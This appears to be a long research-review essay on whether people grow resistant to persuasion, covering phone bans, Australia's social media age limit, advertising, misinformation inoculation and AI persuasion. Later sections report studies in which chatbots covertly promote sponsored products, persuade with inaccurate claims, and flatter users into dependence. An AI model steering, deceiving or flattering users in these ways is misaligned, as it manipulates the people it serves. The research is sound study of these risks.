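School phone bans have had modest effects on social media use. A British team led by Victoria Goodyear compared 1,227 pupils at 30 schools. Those at schools with strict phone rules spent about half an hour less on social media during school hours, but their total use and mental well-being were not clearly different. They probably made up much of the time after school. Because the study compared schools at a single point in time, the results might partly reflect schools adopting strict rules in response to existing phone problems. In Florida, Figlio and Özek found that suspensions rose in the first year of a ban, while test scores improved slightly in the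 second. Better lessons are a good reason for a ban, even if pupils don't learn to resist social media.

### Australia's minimum age

Australia has gone furthest in restricting children's use of social media. Since 10 December 2025, ten platforms, including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube, have had to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Companies that don't can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. Children can still watch public videos without an account.

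The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports the first official results, from surveys of families just before the law took effect and about three months afterwards. The main analysis covered 803 children aged 10 to 15, according to CADE Project's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership*. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) gives the figures for use with or without an account.

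| Share of children or parents | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Child has an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Child uses social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Child says most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Child says those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parent says accounts are common among the child's peers | 73.4% | 60.0% |

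About a fifth of the account holders no longer had accounts, but use fell by much less. Of the children who still had accounts, 50.2% said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37.1% said their accounts already listed them as 16 or older, and 18.2% said the platform had wrongly estimated their age. Few had needed a technical workaround. Most children reported little change in their well-being or offline activities, and they used messaging apps and online games more often.

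Beliefs about what other children were doing changed more than behaviour did. The trap depends partly on the belief that everyone else is on social media, so quitting becomes easier if fewer children think they are missing out. The law could then start a change in customs that continues without much enforcement. That would reverse the order Graham described, in which customs change before the law. But publicity about the ban could have produced the same answers for a few months, and the survey had no comparison group in a country without a ban.

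Barnes and colleagues followed 408 adolescents and found less effect. More than 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms after three months. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15, while it rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. The 18-percentage-point difference between these changes suggests an effect, but the groups were small. In the main analysis, the researchers compared adolescents just below the age limit with those just above it, who should be similar except in whether the law applies to them, and found no clear difference.

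That analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers designed the study to detect a fall in daily use from 90% to 45%, far more than anyone should expect from a rule that platforms had barely enforced. The comparison would also miss any change that spread through friendship groups, since a 16-year-old whose younger friends leave has less reason to log in. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought it too early to conclude that the policy had failed, and wanted to know whether it improved sleep and mental health as well as whether it reduced use.

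Later evidence is mixed. Data from a parental-control app showed that use of TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat was rising again by August among Australians aged 10 to 15 (CNA, *Social media use on the rise among Australian under-16s despite ban*, 2026). Meta reported in December that it had removed 1,536,000 accounts in the ban's first year (The Straits Times, *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*, 2026). Such totals exaggerate the effect because many children have several accounts and can open new ones. According to Social Media Today, platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first months, although Australia has only about 2 million people aged 10 to 15.

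#### Does a ban prevent learning?

Some opponents of Australia's social media ban for children think it stops young people from learning to protect themselves. Renee Jones, whose son was originally a plaintiff in a constitutional challenge to the law, said it would leave young people ignorant of the dangers, and that she wanted her son to become an adult "who can identify the dangers" (ABC News, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026).

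One official finding supports this concern. The share of parents who did not know their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. If children hide their use, parents have fewer chances to warn them or notice a problem.

But learning by experience helps only if the experience does not do too much damage first. Orben's British results suggest that girls are especially vulnerable at 11 to 13, so a minimum age of 16 could protect them while they are least able to benefit from practice. It would not protect them at 19, the other age at which heavier social media use predicted lower life satisfaction. Minimum drinking ages involve the same compromise between protection and practice, and few people think 12-year-olds should learn about alcohol by drinking without limits.

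#### Similar laws elsewhere

Other governments are acting before long-term results are available. Britain announced plans in June 2026 to stop platforms from serving people under 16, and the French National Assembly has passed a bill with an age limit of 15. Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye are also moving towards restrictions, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Governments acted much more slowly on cigarettes, although the evidence of harm was far stronger, so they are moving faster this time more out of caution than because harm has been proven.

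Weak enforcement could make all these laws look less effective than they might be. Australia plans to double its maximum fine to A$99 million, and its regulator is investigating five platforms. If companies begin checking ages properly, later results could be quite different from the three-month results.

### The 2026 court cases

American plaintiffs have sued to make social media companies change their products. Federal law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so many lawsuits argue that design features, such as endless feeds and videos that play automatically, are defective.

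In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube to blame for the depression and anxiety of a young woman who had used social media compulsively since she was a small child. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70% (Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026)). A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from child predators. Meta responded to the Los Angeles verdict by saying that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app" (Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026)).

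The Los Angeles verdict does not settle the scientific dispute. The jury had to decide whether two products had harmed one person, while researchers mostly study averages across thousands of people. A product with a small average effect can still seriously harm someone who starts very young and uses it compulsively.

A judge refused to overturn the verdict, and both companies appealed in July. Meta's $4.2 million share of the award matters little to a company that took in that much about every 13 minutes in 2024. But thousands of similar cases are waiting, and repeated losses could make some features too expensive to keep. Lawsuits led tobacco companies to limit their marketing to young people. If social media companies respond the same way, children will get some protection whether or not they have learned anything about the product.

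## Do people become harder to persuade with experience?

People learn to recognise particular persuasion tactics, but there is little evidence that they become harder to persuade in general. This learning is also harder to judge than learning to avoid a drug, because people need to reject bad arguments while still accepting good ones. Someone who refuses every offer of crack loses nothing, but nobody could safely refuse all persuasion, since doctors, teachers and friends persuade people too.

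### How people learn about persuasion

The marketing researchers Friestad and Wright (1994) argued in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* that people build their own theory of how others try to influence them. According to *Persuasion and attitude change*, a set of course notes, this persuasion knowledge includes beliefs about what marketers want, which tactics they use, and whether those tactics work and are fair. People also use this knowledge when they try to persuade others.

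Persuasion knowledge changes what a message means. A shopper may enjoy a sales assistant's compliment at first, but it becomes a reason for distrust once the shopper realises that the assistant praises everyone who tries on a coat. Noticing this takes attention, though. In experiments by Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani, people who were busy with another task were less likely to suspect a salesperson's motives.

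Much of this learning happens within one person's life. Young children often don't understand that advertisements are meant to sell them something, and most begin to understand this at around eight. But Friestad and Wright also thought that a society's shared knowledge of tactics changes over time, so a tactic that worked on one generation may look obvious to the next. Their model therefore predicts that old tactics will weaken, but because marketers adjust in turn, it doesn't predict that people will become harder to persuade overall.

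### Has advertising become less effective?

If each generation discounted advertising more than the last, sales should respond less to it over time. Researchers measure this response as an elasticity, the percentage change in sales when a company advertises 1% more. In 1984 Gert Assmus, John Farley and Donald Lehmann pooled earlier studies and found an average short-term elasticity of 0.22. In 2011 Raj Sethuraman, Gerard Tellis and Richard Briesch found an average of 0.12. For a brand with sales of $100 million, advertising 10% more would add $2.2 million in sales by the first estimate and $1.2 million by the second.

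The drop may not be real, even though it looks like growing resistance. *New and Enduring Empirical Generalizations on Advertising Elasticity* (2011), an earlier version of the 2011 study, also reported an average of 0.12 but described elasticity as "relatively stable" between 1964 and 2004. The two reviews may also have covered different mixes of products and countries. For example, advertising works better for new products than for established ones, so an average can fall because more of the products studied are established.

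Changes in method are an even better explanation. In *Meta-analysis of advertising effectiveness*, Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch (2025) analysed 538 estimates from 40 studies. When they took a simple average, as earlier reviewers had, the short-term elasticity was 0.09. When they gave precise estimates more weight and corrected for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to report large positive results and leave out the rest, it fell to 0.0008. That would bring the $100 million brand $8,000 in extra sales. The corrected long-term elasticity was 0.03, or $300,000, and neither corrected figure was clearly different from zero.

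Changing the method therefore moved the average almost as much as the whole drop from 0.22 to 0.12. Corrections this large depend on assumptions about which results went unpublished, but MSI's *How Well Do TV Ads Really Work?* also describes an analysis of individual brands that found television advertising less effective than the published literature suggests. If advertising never worked as well as early researchers believed, less of the drop can be explained by consumers learning to resist it.

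Korkames and colleagues also found that the elasticities in the original studies had risen slightly, by 0.00004 a year, or about 0.002 over 50 years. Internet advertising, the newest kind, had the highest elasticity. Growing resistance would produce the opposite pattern. But elasticity is an imperfect measure of resistance, because a company that already advertises heavily may gain little from advertising 10% more, even if its customers are no harder to persuade than before.

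Click rates on web banners fell much further. When the website HotWired ran some of the first banner advertisements in 1994, about 44% of the people who saw one from AT&T reportedly clicked on it. By the 2010s, people typically clicked on about 0.1% of the banners shown. Novelty explains part of the drop, since early users were curious and saw few banners. Eye-tracking studies found that people had also learned to skip the parts of a page where advertisements usually appear.

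People learned where not to look, mostly from their own browsing, and this took years rather than generations. That habit offers no protection when advertisements appear elsewhere, and companies have since put them among search results, news stories and friends' posts.

### Can warnings protect people in advance?

In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people could build up resistance to persuasion much as they do to a virus. In this approach, called inoculation, psychologists warn people that someone may try to mislead them, then show them a weakened example of the argument or tactic and explain what is wrong with it.

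Recent trials have mostly dealt with misinformation. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five short videos about tactics such as scapegoating and emotionally manipulative language. They tested the videos in six randomised trials with 6,464 people and in a study of 22,632 YouTube users. Viewers became better at recognising the tactics, and those in the trials also made better choices about what they would share.

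*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) used five trials with 11,759 people to measure how long such protection lasts. In one trial, participants read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether humans cause global warming. Participants with no preparation lowered their average estimate of the share of scientists who agree from 84% to 80%. Those who had first read an inoculation message raised theirs from 85% to 92%, so the message probably taught them about the scientific consensus as well as protecting them from the petition.

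The table gives inoculated people's advantage over a comparison group in standard deviations. An advantage of 0.74 puts the average inoculated person ahead of about 77% of the comparison group. Some participants also received a booster session after eight or nine days.

| Type of inoculation | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about climate science | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
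| Game about six tactics | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Video about emotional language | 0.30 | Not measured | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text lost half its effect in about a week. Forgetting then slowed. If the effect had kept halving at that rate, it would have been below 0.1 after 29 days. The video's effect was smaller but lasted better in this trial, although the researchers concluded from all their video trials that the effect could disappear within two weeks.

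How long the protection lasted depended mainly on how much people remembered. The best booster for the video repeated how to spot emotional manipulation, and raised the effect to 0.44. A booster that only reminded viewers of the threat left it at 0.26, hardly better than no booster at all, so feeling threatened by misinformation evidently does little for people who have forgotten what to look for. Boosters are also unreliable, since players who received one for the game remembered more of its lessons but were not clearly better at judging false news.

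Repeated practice can make the benefits last longer. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* cites an earlier study in which the benefits of a 15-minute game wore off after two months, but lasted for three months when researchers kept testing the players. Three months is still far shorter than the decades for which people remembered what crack or cigarettes had done.

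The effects also tend to be smaller for broader audiences. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) tested three videos on 19,735 people aged 45 and over and found improvements of 0.08 to 0.38 standard deviations. Google had shown the videos to more than 120 million YouTube users before the 2024 European elections. Surveys on YouTube found an average improvement of only 1.53%.

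Researchers still don't know whether inoculation changes what people post. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) targeted 967,640 Twitter accounts with either an inoculation video or a control video and found no meaningful difference in what the two groups shared. But only about 7.5% of the accounts had probably been exposed to a video, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. The results also changed, and sometimes reversed, depending on the period the researchers analysed.

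### Do people become more accurate or only more suspicious?

Someone can spot more false news by getting better at telling it from true news, or just by calling more news false. Suppose a person sees 100 false headlines and 100 true ones, and labels 60 of the false ones and 20 of the true ones as false. The table shows two ways the person could label 75 false headlines correctly instead of 60.

| | False headlines labelled false | True headlines labelled false | Total correct out of 200 |
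|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75 minus 15 = 60 | 20 | 140 |
| More suspicious | 75 | 34 | 141 |
| More accurate | 75 | 20 | 155 |

The suspicious person catches 15 more false headlines but wrongly rejects 14 more true ones. A study that counted only the false headlines would give both people the same score.

In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford describes how Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed earlier inoculation experiments in 2023 and found that people had become more suspicious but no more accurate. A year later, a separate team reached a similar conclusion from its own data.

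Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, then analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found the opposite, that inoculated people became more accurate and no more suspicious. Stafford finds this fairly persuasive but notes that all the data came from the researchers' own group. If their false headlines were unrealistically easy to spot, for example, more experiments of the same kind would not fix the problem.

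*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* combined 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and again found that prebunking made people more suspicious but not more accurate. Paying people for correct answers did improve their accuracy, without making them more suspicious. Apparently, many people could tell true from false better than they usually do if they made the effort. The dispute remains open, and the answer may depend on how closely the test resembles the training.

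### Do younger generations do better?

Andrew Guess, Jonathan Nagler and Joshua Tucker compared Americans' survey answers with their Facebook activity during the 2016 election campaign. People over 65 shared nearly seven times as many articles from fake news sites as those aged 18 to 29, although most people of every age shared none.

Biddlestone and colleagues review several possible reasons. Older people may forget where they heard a claim, put more trust in people they know, or have weaker digital skills. Memory loss is an age effect, so today's young people will eventually have it too. Weaker digital skills could be a cohort effect that disappears as people who grew up online age. A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

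Even if young adults shared fewer false stories, growing up with the internet had evidently not taught them to recognise false headlines. In 2023 psychologists at the University of Cambridge published a test that asks people to judge whether 20 headlines are real or false, and the polling company YouGov gave it to 1,516 American adults. Among those aged 65 and over, 36% got more than 16 right, compared with 11% of those aged 18 to 29. People who spent more of their free time online also did worse.

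The evidence on fraud is also mixed. In the US Federal Trade Commission's data for 2023, 44% of people in their twenties who reported a fraud had lost money, compared with 25% of people in their seventies. But the older victims lost more, a median of about $800 compared with $480, perhaps because they had more money to lose. These figures come from complaints rather than a random survey. Older people may be more likely to report a fraud they spotted in time, which would make them look more resistant than they are.

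Who loses money also depends on the type of fraud. Older people are particularly likely to lose money to callers who pretend to fix their computers, while younger people lose it more often to fake online shops and job offers. Each group seems vulnerable to the frauds that fit its circumstances, so neither is simply warier than the other.

Even being cheated does not reliably protect people from being cheated again. Some criminals contact earlier victims and offer to recover their money for a fee, a trick that works only on people who know they were cheated. Training also helps less than employers hope. In a trial with about 19,500 UC San Diego Health employees, those who received training fell for simulated phishing emails almost as often as those who didn't.

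### Were people ever gullible?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people were never very gullible. If speakers could easily deceive listeners, listening would have done our ancestors more harm than good, and they would have evolved to stop listening. Humans developed what Mercier calls open vigilance. They compare a claim with what they already believe, consider the arguments for it, and ask whether the speaker is competent and honest. When these checks give them no reason to accept a claim, they usually reject it.

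Mercier's main evidence is that mass persuasion usually fails. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American election campaigns, which compared people who received a message with people who did not. They estimated that the average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Nazi propaganda worked best in places that were already antisemitic. Mercier accepts that people hold many false beliefs, but thinks they rarely act on them. For example, many Americans said they believed that a Washington pizzeria was holding children captive, but only one went there with a gun to free them.

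Research on false news partly supports this. *Spotting False News and Doubting True News* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined many experiments and found that people could generally tell true news from false, and doubted true news more than they believed false news. The John Templeton Foundation's *Gullibility's Mirror Image* describes a similar finding by the psychologist Bertram Gawronski and colleagues, that bias more often makes people reject truths than accept falsehoods.

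If Mercier is right, weak persuasion today doesn't show that society has adapted, because persuasion was already weak in the past. And vigilance that people are born with doesn't build up from one generation to the next.

But a low success rate is enough for many persuaders. Someone who sends a million fraudulent emails and deceives one recipient in 10,000 still has 100 victims. False beliefs can also be deadly when they give people a reason not to change. Tobacco companies gave smokers such a reason by spreading doubt about the harms of smoking. A tendency to reject unwelcome claims would have helped the companies by making smokers more likely to dismiss health warnings.

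Checking whether a claim is false also does little to protect people from claims that are true but misleading. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand studied vaccine stories on Facebook in the United States in 2021. They estimated that stories fact-checkers had not flagged as false reduced people's willingness to be vaccinated 46 times as much as flagged misinformation did, largely because far more people saw the unflagged stories. One of the most popular was an accurate report that a doctor had died two weeks after a vaccination, which encouraged readers to assume that the vaccine was responsible.

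Mercier's argument is strongest where people already know something about the subject or the speaker, and weaker where they don't or where a persuader can fake competence and goodwill, as a stranger or an AI model can online.

### General wariness or a list of known tricks?

The best test is whether people can use a lesson when nobody has told them it applies. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, showed people one of the videos about emotional manipulation while they scrolled through a simulated feed. In four trials with 3,832 people, the video reduced sharing of manipulative posts only when every post in the feed was written for research on emotional manipulation. The benefit disappeared when the feed included posts that used other tactics or consisted of real tweets. The viewers had learned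 to recognise the tactic when tested on it, but did not look for it while browsing.

The result may depend on the lesson. *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic* (McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues, 2023) also used a simulated feed, with 2,430 people in Britain and real examples of misinformation. Inoculation did reduce engagement with the misinformation, although the protection varied from post to post.

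Participants in the video trials by Maertens and colleagues applied what they had learned to written posts on subjects the video had not covered. But the same paper cites a meta-analysis that found larger effects from inoculation against specific claims than against general tactics, so a broader lesson seems to give less protection against any one message.

Children who grew up with web advertising can learn to recognize one kind of advertisement and still miss another. In 2016 researchers at Stanford University asked American middle school students to judge items on a news website's home page. Most could identify an ordinary advertisement, but more than 80% thought an advertisement marked "sponsored content" was a real news story.

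Experience therefore mostly teaches people to recognize known tricks. It may also make them more suspicious in general, but then they reject true claims along with false ones. Knowing these tricks is still useful because they remain in use and new people keep encountering them. But, like lessons about drugs, this knowledge goes out of date when the tactics change.

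## Does familiarity with AI make people harder for it to persuade?

There is no good evidence yet that using AI makes people harder for AI to persuade. People become warier of an AI model when someone shows them that its advice was wrong or warns them that it may be trying to change their minds, but using it more doesn't seem to have this effect. ChatGPT only came out in late 2022, so researchers can compare heavy users with light users but can't yet compare generations.

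### How persuasive is AI now?

Until recently, AI was about as persuasive as an ordinary person. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders. But more than half of those studies tested single messages that participants couldn't reply to, and several used models that were already old.

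Newer models are more persuasive than human experts, at least in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a partner who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The partner was either a person or one of several AI models, and nobody told participants which. A comparison group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

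The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Persuader | Change in agreement, compared with the control group |
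|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | 12.9 points |

AI won mainly by giving people more information, faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims AI made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the human and AI groups, those that made more claims persuaded people more.

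Inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of the claims were wrong. Inoculation teaches people to spot manipulative tactics, but a long list of plausible facts doesn't look like a manipulative tactic.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after chatting with AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Compared with a control group, AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by 7 pence. Linch (2026), at the research organisation Forethought, cautions in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that we may not learn much about larger donations from decisions about pennies.

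Most of the effect on opinions wore off. Five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the proposals again. AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% range 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining effect could easily have been due to chance (range −1.1 to 1.9). In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers detectably affected a new decision made about four and a half months later.

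The fading isn't evidence of resistance to AI, because AI had already changed these people's minds, and the effect of human persuaders faded at least as much. Some effects last longer. Linch cites an earlier experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later. Someone who talks to AI every day could also hear the same argument again before the effect of the last conversation had faded. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

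### Do experienced users resist more?

The most direct comparison comes from *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), which measured how far people moved towards the side that a model took on political topics. A test planned in advance found no difference between people who knew such models well and people who didn't. Trust in the models and following a wider range of news made no difference either.

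This comparison is hard to interpret, however, because people choose how much to use AI. If those who find AI convincing use it more, they could become more resistant with experience and still be about as easy to persuade as people who rarely use it. Studies that follow the same people over time would provide better evidence.

Understanding how AI works may do more than using it to make people harder to persuade. Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel (2025) found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it, partly because it seemed magical to them. The finding is about willingness to use AI for a task, so it doesn't show that AI persuades these people more. But it suggests that AI loses some of its appeal when people learn how it works, which many heavy users never do.

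No group seems to be immune to persuasion by AI. Hackenburg and colleagues divided their participants in 14 ways, by demographics, politics and psychology, and AI clearly outperformed human persuaders in 45 of the 49 groups. Its advantage was somewhat smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less). These figures compare AI with human persuaders, so a group that was harder for both to persuade would not stand out.

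A good test for generational change would have one unchanged model argue the same case to a new group of 20-year-olds every few years. If each group changed their minds less than the one before, that would show people were becoming more resistant. Comparing past experiments can't show this, because models improved so much between 2023 and 2026 that people could have become more resistant and still been persuaded more.

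### Do people learn from repeated conversations?

A few studies have followed the same people through several conversations. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 770 Italian adults talked to an AI model once a week for four weeks in spring 2025. Each participant kept the same model throughout and discussed a single topic, which was climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. After each session, they rated how much their opinion had changed and how strongly they still held their original view.

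*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) found that people's convictions tended to stay the same, even after repeated exposure to AI's arguments. This doesn't show that exposure made them more resistant, because someone whose views barely change in either the first week or the fourth was already resistant at the start.

The study's design also encouraged people to resist persuasion. The website suggested that participants ask for details, offer counterarguments or question the model's certainty, and hidden instructions told the model to point out fallacies in participants' messages. Fewer than a third of the people who registered were included in the final data, and those who found the conversations unpleasant may have been more likely to drop out.

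*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) varied the AI's track record instead. Participants answered 30 difficult two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned to it. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. The researchers used the fifth to test how much participants now relied on it.

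| | Assistant had been right | Assistant had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
| Participants did not see the correct answers | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

When participants saw the correct answers, most of them learned to reject bad advice within a handful of conversations. They tended to trust the assistant at first and became warier only after it was wrong. Without the answers, they learned nothing useful about the assistant, and the difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant. In another of the experiments, participants trusted AI advisers more than human ones (83% against 65%).

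The questions were too hard for people to easily check the advice themselves. In a preliminary test, students got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. Many things people ask AI about are similarly hard to check. A programmer who gets bad code may find out within minutes, but bad medical or financial advice can take years to do visible harm, and on most political questions nobody can supply the correct answer. Experience should therefore teach people to distrust AI mainly where mistakes show up quickly.

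The evidence on who resists best is also mixed. Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy thinking hard (a trait called need for cognition) were best able to resist the assistant, but the analysis of the Italian data found that such people were more susceptible. One possible reason is that the Italian participants rated their own changes of opinion, and thoughtful people may be more willing to admit that an argument affected them.

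### Why do people argue less with AI?

People may resist persuasion less when they know they are talking to AI. In experiments described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that always argued against their view. Some knew they were talking to an AI chatbot, while others believed they were talking to another participant. Those who knew it was AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

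Participants seem to have thought that arguing with AI was pointless. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, often because they assumed that its position was fixed or that it could not hold a real opinion. Arguing back helps people resist persuasion because they have to think of reasons for their own view, which strengthens it. People who don't bother to argue miss out on this protection.

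Tomaino also found that participants argued more, and AI's advantage shrank, when researchers told them that the AI could change its mind or asked them to try to persuade it. The advantage disappeared when the AI sent a single message that participants couldn't reply to.

Experience might therefore help if it taught people that AI models sometimes change their answers, but it could also teach them that the models don't. MIT Sloan reports on a study in which Boston Consulting Group employees questioned a model's recommendations for a business case. The more they challenged the model, the more strongly it argued for its original answer. People who see this often enough may conclude that arguing is pointless, which Tomaino's results suggest would make them easier to persuade.

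### Do labels and warnings help?

Telling people that AI wrote a message does little to protect them from being persuaded by it. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans messages about public policies. They told some participants that an AI model had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told a third group nothing about who wrote it. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but all three groups changed their views by similar amounts. Previous experience with AI did not alter this result.

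Those were single messages, where Tomaino also found no advantage for AI. In a conversation, a label could even backfire, because people who know they are talking to an AI may see no point in arguing with it.

Labelling an advertisement may not help much more. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each chose one to receive after the study. The researchers had designated a random fifth of the catalogue as "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The last column of the table shows how accurately participants identified the promoted books afterwards, counting those who had noticed no bias as zero.

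| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

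The share of participants choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels together, but this difference could be due to chance. Labels may still help, because the margin of error runs from a fall of about 12 points to a slight rise, and the labelled version ran about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants. Even a 12-point fall would leave the chatbot very effective.

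Participants also had little reason to resist, because the researchers had chosen the sponsored books at random and the sponsored books were no worse on average than the others. But once participants learned how the chatbot had steered them, the share who preferred their book to a $1 bonus fell by about 5 percentage points. It fell just as much among those who had seen the labels, so they evidently hadn't learned everything they would have wanted to know from them. The chatbot's most effective techniques were raising doubts about the other books and describing them blandly, and readers can't detect either from a label on the sponsored book.

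A warning that explains what AI might do seems to work better. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told participants that people can instruct AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this warning reduced the change in political attitudes by 48% (95% range 37% to 60%). It made no clear difference when participants were also told which side the model would take. Friestad and Wright's idea of persuasion knowledge predicts this kind of effect.

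The 48% figure could be too low because the model usually argued against a participant's first answer, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a more moderate one the second time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. If some of the change came from this, the warning removed a larger share of the actual persuasion. The figure could also be too high, because participants who had just read a warning about manipulation may have been reluctant to admit that AI had changed their minds.

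Warnings that protect people from propaganda can also make them reject good arguments. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), researchers told some people that a model was politically biased before it talked to them about a misconception. Those people found the model less persuasive, trusted AI chatbots slightly less in general and were less willing to let AI challenge their views again. Orchinik and Rand's warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI, but their experiments did not test whether it also made people resist beneficial persuasion.

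More active teaching has had some success too. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants role-played a language model going through training. They learned more about AI, and it was then less likely to persuade them. Neither their trust in AI nor how well they thought they understood it explained the effect, so people who feel they understand AI are not necessarily protected.

None of this shows that people would learn the lesson on their own, because someone had to write the warning or design the training. Orchinik and Rand also measured its effect within a single session. Like inoculation, a warning read only once may wear off within weeks.

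### Flattery and companionship

Long use can also make people easier to influence, because they may come to like and trust the model. Jones and colleagues examined their participants' conversations and found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. They did not vary flattery experimentally, so the association may partly reflect people who were already inclined to agree.

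Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. If people prefer the model that misleads them, more experience will lead them to return to it rather than become wary.

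Companionship has been studied less, but early results are similar. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly AI models tried to form a relationship with users and followed people for four weeks. People enjoyed the conversations less over time, which is consistent with the novelty wearing off. But they showed more signs of attachment and became more interested in having AI companions in future.

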